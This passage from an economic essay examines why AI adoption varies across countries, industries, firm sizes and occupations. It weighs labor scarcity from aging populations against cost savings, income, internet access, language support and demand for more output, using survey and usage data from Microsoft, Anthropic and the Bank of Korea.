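If anything, the younger countries use more AI. Japan has one of the oldest populations and the lowest figure in the table. The United Arab Emirates, which recruits most of its workers from abroad and has few residents over 65, has the highest. Singapore is harder to classify because its citizens are aging quickly but it brings in many younger foreign workers.

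This doesn't contradict Nguyen, who found more adoption in aging countries after accounting for income and internet use. Most of the adopting firms in Nguyen's study had bought robots or other production equipment, while Microsoft counts anyone who opens a chatbot, including students and people without jobs.

South Korea's AI adoption has risen too fast for labor scarcity from an aging population to explain the increase. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* reports that the country's adoption rate rose by 15 percentage points in a year, to 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links an earlier part of the surge to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than previous models.

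Japan had a similar language problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 percent in Japanese and 70 percent in English on a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-5's scores in the two languages were about two points apart on a harder version of the test. The share of people in Japan using AI grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

Growth in other countries also suggests that language is a factor. Twelve of the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest over that period are in Asia, including Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia, which have young populations. The ranking is by percentage increase, which favors countries that started with low use, but an aging workforce still can't explain the growth in both Laos and Japan.

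Labor scarcity may still have mattered in South Korea and Japan. Employers who had been short of staff for years would have had a reason to adopt AI as soon as it worked in their language, and the usage data can't rule that out.

### AI use by employees in South Korea

Surveys of employees measure AI use at work better than counts of all users do. IANS's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026) reports a Bank of Korea finding that 66.5 percent of South Korean employees surveyed used generative AI in 2026, up from 51.8 percent a year earlier. The bank compared this with 43 percent in the United States and 31.5 percent in Germany. South Korea and Germany are both aging faster than the United States, yet the American figure falls between theirs. The American and German figures come from separate research, so differences in the questions asked may explain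 some of the gap.

The survey also shows how AI can be worth paying for even without a staff shortage. Respondents said AI cut the time they spent on tasks by 9.2 percent, or about 16 hours a month for someone who works 40 hours a week. Paying subscribers spent an average of $37 a month, or about $2.30 for each hour saved, far below typical wages in a rich country.

An employer gains from the time AI saves only if it pays for fewer hours or gets more work done. The Bank of Korea found no clear relationship between the time people saved and improvements in the volume or quality of their work. Some employees may have had an easier day, which would be a reason for them to use AI but not for their employer to buy it.

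### Income and internet access

A country's income predicts its AI use better than the age of its population does. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between GDP and Microsoft's measure of AI use. Anthropic sees the same pattern in the use of its AI model, Claude. In September 2025, it reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Australia now ranks first, at more than six times, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

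The cost-saving explanation predicts the higher use of AI in rich countries, since an hour of saved work is worth more where wages are high. But people in rich countries are also more likely to have a computer and a reliable connection. Microsoft's report gives figures for the Global North (roughly the richer countries) and the Global South.

| First quarter of 2026 | Global North | Global South |
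|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| People with internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| AI users per 100 people online | 31 | 23 |

If internet access in the South rose to the North's level and the new users took up AI at the same rate as people already online, AI use there would reach about 21 percent. That would close almost half of the gap with the North. The 21 percent figure is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated.

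Wages could explain some of what remains, but so could digital skills and the price of AI. A $20 monthly subscription is a small expense for an Australian office worker and a large one for many Nigerians. Low income can therefore hold back AI use both by making AI less affordable and by making the work it saves less valuable. Country averages don't show which effect matters more.

Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems, and suggest that AI use depends more on the kind of work people do than on their income. Claude use in Australia is highest in New South Wales and Victoria, where income is slightly below the national average. Anthropic attributes this to the two states' many workers in finance, professional services and technology. Anthropic (2026) also found that Americans use Claude more in states with more computer and mathematical professionals. In the 2025 data, Utah's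 use per person was just behind that of Washington, DC, the highest in the country. Utah has the youngest population of any state, so aging can hardly explain its high use.

These early leads may not last. Claude use has been evening out across the United States, and Anthropic estimated that use per person would be equal in every state within two to five years if the trend continued. The local mix of jobs may therefore affect when people start using AI more than whether they eventually do.

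Regulation probably explains little of the variation among rich countries. France, Ireland, Germany and Italy all come under the European Union's AI Act, yet AI use ranged from 30 percent in Italy to 48 percent in Ireland. Regulation may matter more to a hospital that wants to use AI to read scans than to someone who wants help with an email.

### AI as a workforce policy in East Asia

Several East Asian governments explicitly want AI to make up for missing workers. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, covers South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore. Companies there struggle to hire because workforces are shrinking, workers' skills don't match the jobs available, and politics and law limit immigration. The governments hope to build AI into production, services and training so that the remaining workers can do more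 or move to where employers need them most. They can draw on a long tradition of coordinating with private companies.

People may use AI for different reasons than their governments have for promoting it. AI use differs widely among these countries even though their governments have similar aims. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age adults using generative AI was 64.3 percent in Singapore, 40.6 percent in South Korea and 24.7 percent in Japan. Taiwan's share was 31.8 percent in the first quarter. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly, which makes China hard to compare with the others. Japan's demographics give it at least as strong a reason as Singapore to want AI, but its share of users is less than half of Singapore's.

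Zhuang also describes a mismatch that limits what AI can do about these shortages today. More East Asians have earned degrees over the past two decades, while demand for workers has stayed strong in services, skilled trades, manufacturing and farming. Generative AI is best at the office work that graduates are trained for. A shipyard that can't find welders gains little from software that drafts reports. That software may also increase competition for graduates who already can't find office jobs.

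Zhuang thinks the focus on generative AI leads people to underestimate what AI could do for physical jobs. If so, labor scarcity could have more influence on deployment once machines can do those jobs reliably. Governments could also speed up deployment by paying part of the cost, as Japan's prefectures did for care robots. Microsoft counts national policy and better models among the likely reasons for Japan's recent growth in AI use.

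### Industries that use AI most

In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Bonney and colleagues. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 percent. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows the same survey's national results by industry. Farming, transportation and construction lag behind other industries, and manufacturing is in the lower half.

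The industries where employers complain most about hiring are thus among those that use AI least. This counts against scarcity as the main driver so far, but less than it might seem, because a builder who is short of bricklayers may want AI badly and find nothing useful to buy, just as lettuce growers had no harvesting machine when they lost their braceros. The industry data show that a shortage isn't enough to bring AI in, but not what employers would do if AI were as good at laying bricks as it is at writing code.

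Large firms also use AI more than small ones. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarized the Census Bureau's figures up to May 2026, gives a rate of 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and less than 20 percent for those with four or fewer. Use among firms with fewer than 20 workers had barely changed since December. One empty post can leave a quarter of the work undone in a four-person firm, so unfilled jobs alone would give small firms at least as much reason to use AI as large ones. The higher rate among large firms fits the cost-saving explanation better, because they can spread the cost of setting up AI over many similar tasks. They also have technical staff to set it up.

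AI use has grown among European firms too, but the American survey covers later dates and different kinds of firms, so the two sets of figures don't show whether American or European firms use AI more.

### Occupations and pay

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) matches Claude sessions to the occupations whose workers usually do each task. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 percent of use, but only 4 percent of American workers have such jobs. Transportation, food preparation and construction account for a much smaller share of use than of employment.

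Programmers are well paid, so their heavy use of Claude fits the cost-saving explanation. But high pay doesn't guarantee heavy use either. Management, also well paid, accounts for 7 percent of American jobs but only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but they apparently use Claude for tasks other than managing. Many respondents said AI can't do judgment or management well.

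A fairer test of the role of wages would compare tasks that AI can do equally well but that differ in pay. Anthropic's data on computing costs allow a partial version of this comparison. Anthropic measured how many tokens (small pieces of text) Claude processed in each work conversation. Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the tasks of the lowest-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors about $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks.

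People therefore seem willing to spend more on AI when the work is more valuable. But the relationship is loose. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. About 44 percent of the relationship comes from the kind of output people want, since building an app takes far more computing than explaining something.

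The conversations about well-paid work also involved about 1.5 times as many exchanges between Claude and the user. If people were using Claude to avoid paying an expert, one might expect them to hand over the work with fewer exchanges. Anthropic suggests that the pattern looks more like helping workers than displacing them. But a company could still save on pay if each expert did the work of two with AI.

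Claude is only one company's product, and programmers may prefer it to its rivals. Much of its use is also unrelated to work. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, personal use accounts for about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and almost 50 percent on weekends. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. Employers' wage costs and vacancies don't explain these conversations, so usage totals measure AI's popularity better than they measure automation.

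### AI use as hiring slowed

The two explanations also differ on what should happen when workers become easier to hire. The US job openings rate fell by almost half between March 2022 and December 2025, and technical hiring fell at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied.

AI use grew during the same period. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 percent of American firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched those plans. Over 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Part of this increase comes from the Census Bureau broadening its survey question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. But the new wording doesn't account for the growth before then.

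AI use kept growing as job openings became rarer. It should have slowed if employers were adopting AI mainly because they couldn't find workers, so the timing fits the cost-saving explanation better.

This data does not prove that cost savings drove adoption, or that AI caused the fall in hiring, which began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Shortages of particular specialists also don't show up in national figures. A company could have plenty of applicants for junior positions and still use AI because it can't find an experienced tax lawyer. If the AI then did so much of the work that the company stopped recruiting, the result would look like automation in a slack labor market.

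Software developers use AI more than almost anyone, yet their employment in the United States has grown, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI caused the slowdown in hiring. According to Microsoft's report, American developer employment reached a record 2.2 million in 2025, up 8.5 percent in a year. In March 2026 it was about 4 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI coding tools, but the 2026 figures come from official statistics.

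Microsoft's explanation is that companies order more software when it gets cheaper. Suppose a company employs 100 developers to write 100 programs a year, and AI then halves the developer time each program takes.

| Programs the company now wants | Developers it needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 150 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 |

Employment grows only if the company wants more than twice as many programs. Demand for software may have grown that much in 2025, but demand for accounting, for example, may not have, since a company doesn't need more sets of accounts when they become cheaper. Total developer employment can also rise while large firms hire fewer beginners, as Raymond and Dillon found.

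### Using AI to do more, or do it sooner

In the bottom rows of that table, the company buys AI because it wants more programs than before, not because of a labor shortage or to save on existing work. In the orchard, a grower might use a machine that picks for $0.25 a kilo, even though pickers are available for $0.20, because the machine gets the fruit to market a week earlier, when each kilo sells for $0.10 more. After paying the higher picking cost, the grower makes an extra $0.05 a kilo.

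This motive can justify spending that wage savings alone might not. Suppose a company spends $2,400 a day on AI for each of its researchers, and a researcher costs $200 an hour. For wage savings to cover that, the AI would have to save each researcher 12 hours a day.

This is possible because agents can work in parallel and overnight. But if they completed only half of the three-hour tasks they received, the researcher would have to assign eight a day and then work out which had failed. A company racing to launch a new product has a simpler reason to spend this much, because results are worth far more to it this month than next year.

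Scarcity could also contribute. If very few people can do this research, the company can't easily hire more researchers at any wage, so giving its existing ones more AI is the next best option.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic itself, reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, counting only agents that staff interact with. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. The same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring better people.

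Junior positions have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Anthropic may be saving money on junior staff, but the share can fall even while the number of junior hires rises. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it builds AI, gets it more cheaply than its customers do, and has especially strong reasons to hurry. A dental practice with a steady number of patients, for example, has much less use for six times as many working hours.

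Some evidence suggests that ordinary workers use AI for new work too. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 58 percent of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they could not have created a year earlier. This figure is self-reported and comes from a company that sells AI. It also seems to conflict with the Bank of Korea's finding that saved time didn't clearly lead to more or better work, though both could be true because doing new kinds of work is different from doing more of the same work.

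Where it does apply, the desire for more output could spread AI faster than either of the other motives, because a company can keep adding AI for as long as the extra work is worth the price. A company that uses AI to cover vacancies needs no more of it once the work is getting done, and one that wants to cut its wage bill can't save more than it pays in wages.

At Anthropic, the limiting factor is now people's attention. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have started building tools to monitor the agents instead, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise. Workers who can judge the quality of AI output can therefore become scarcer as AI use grows.
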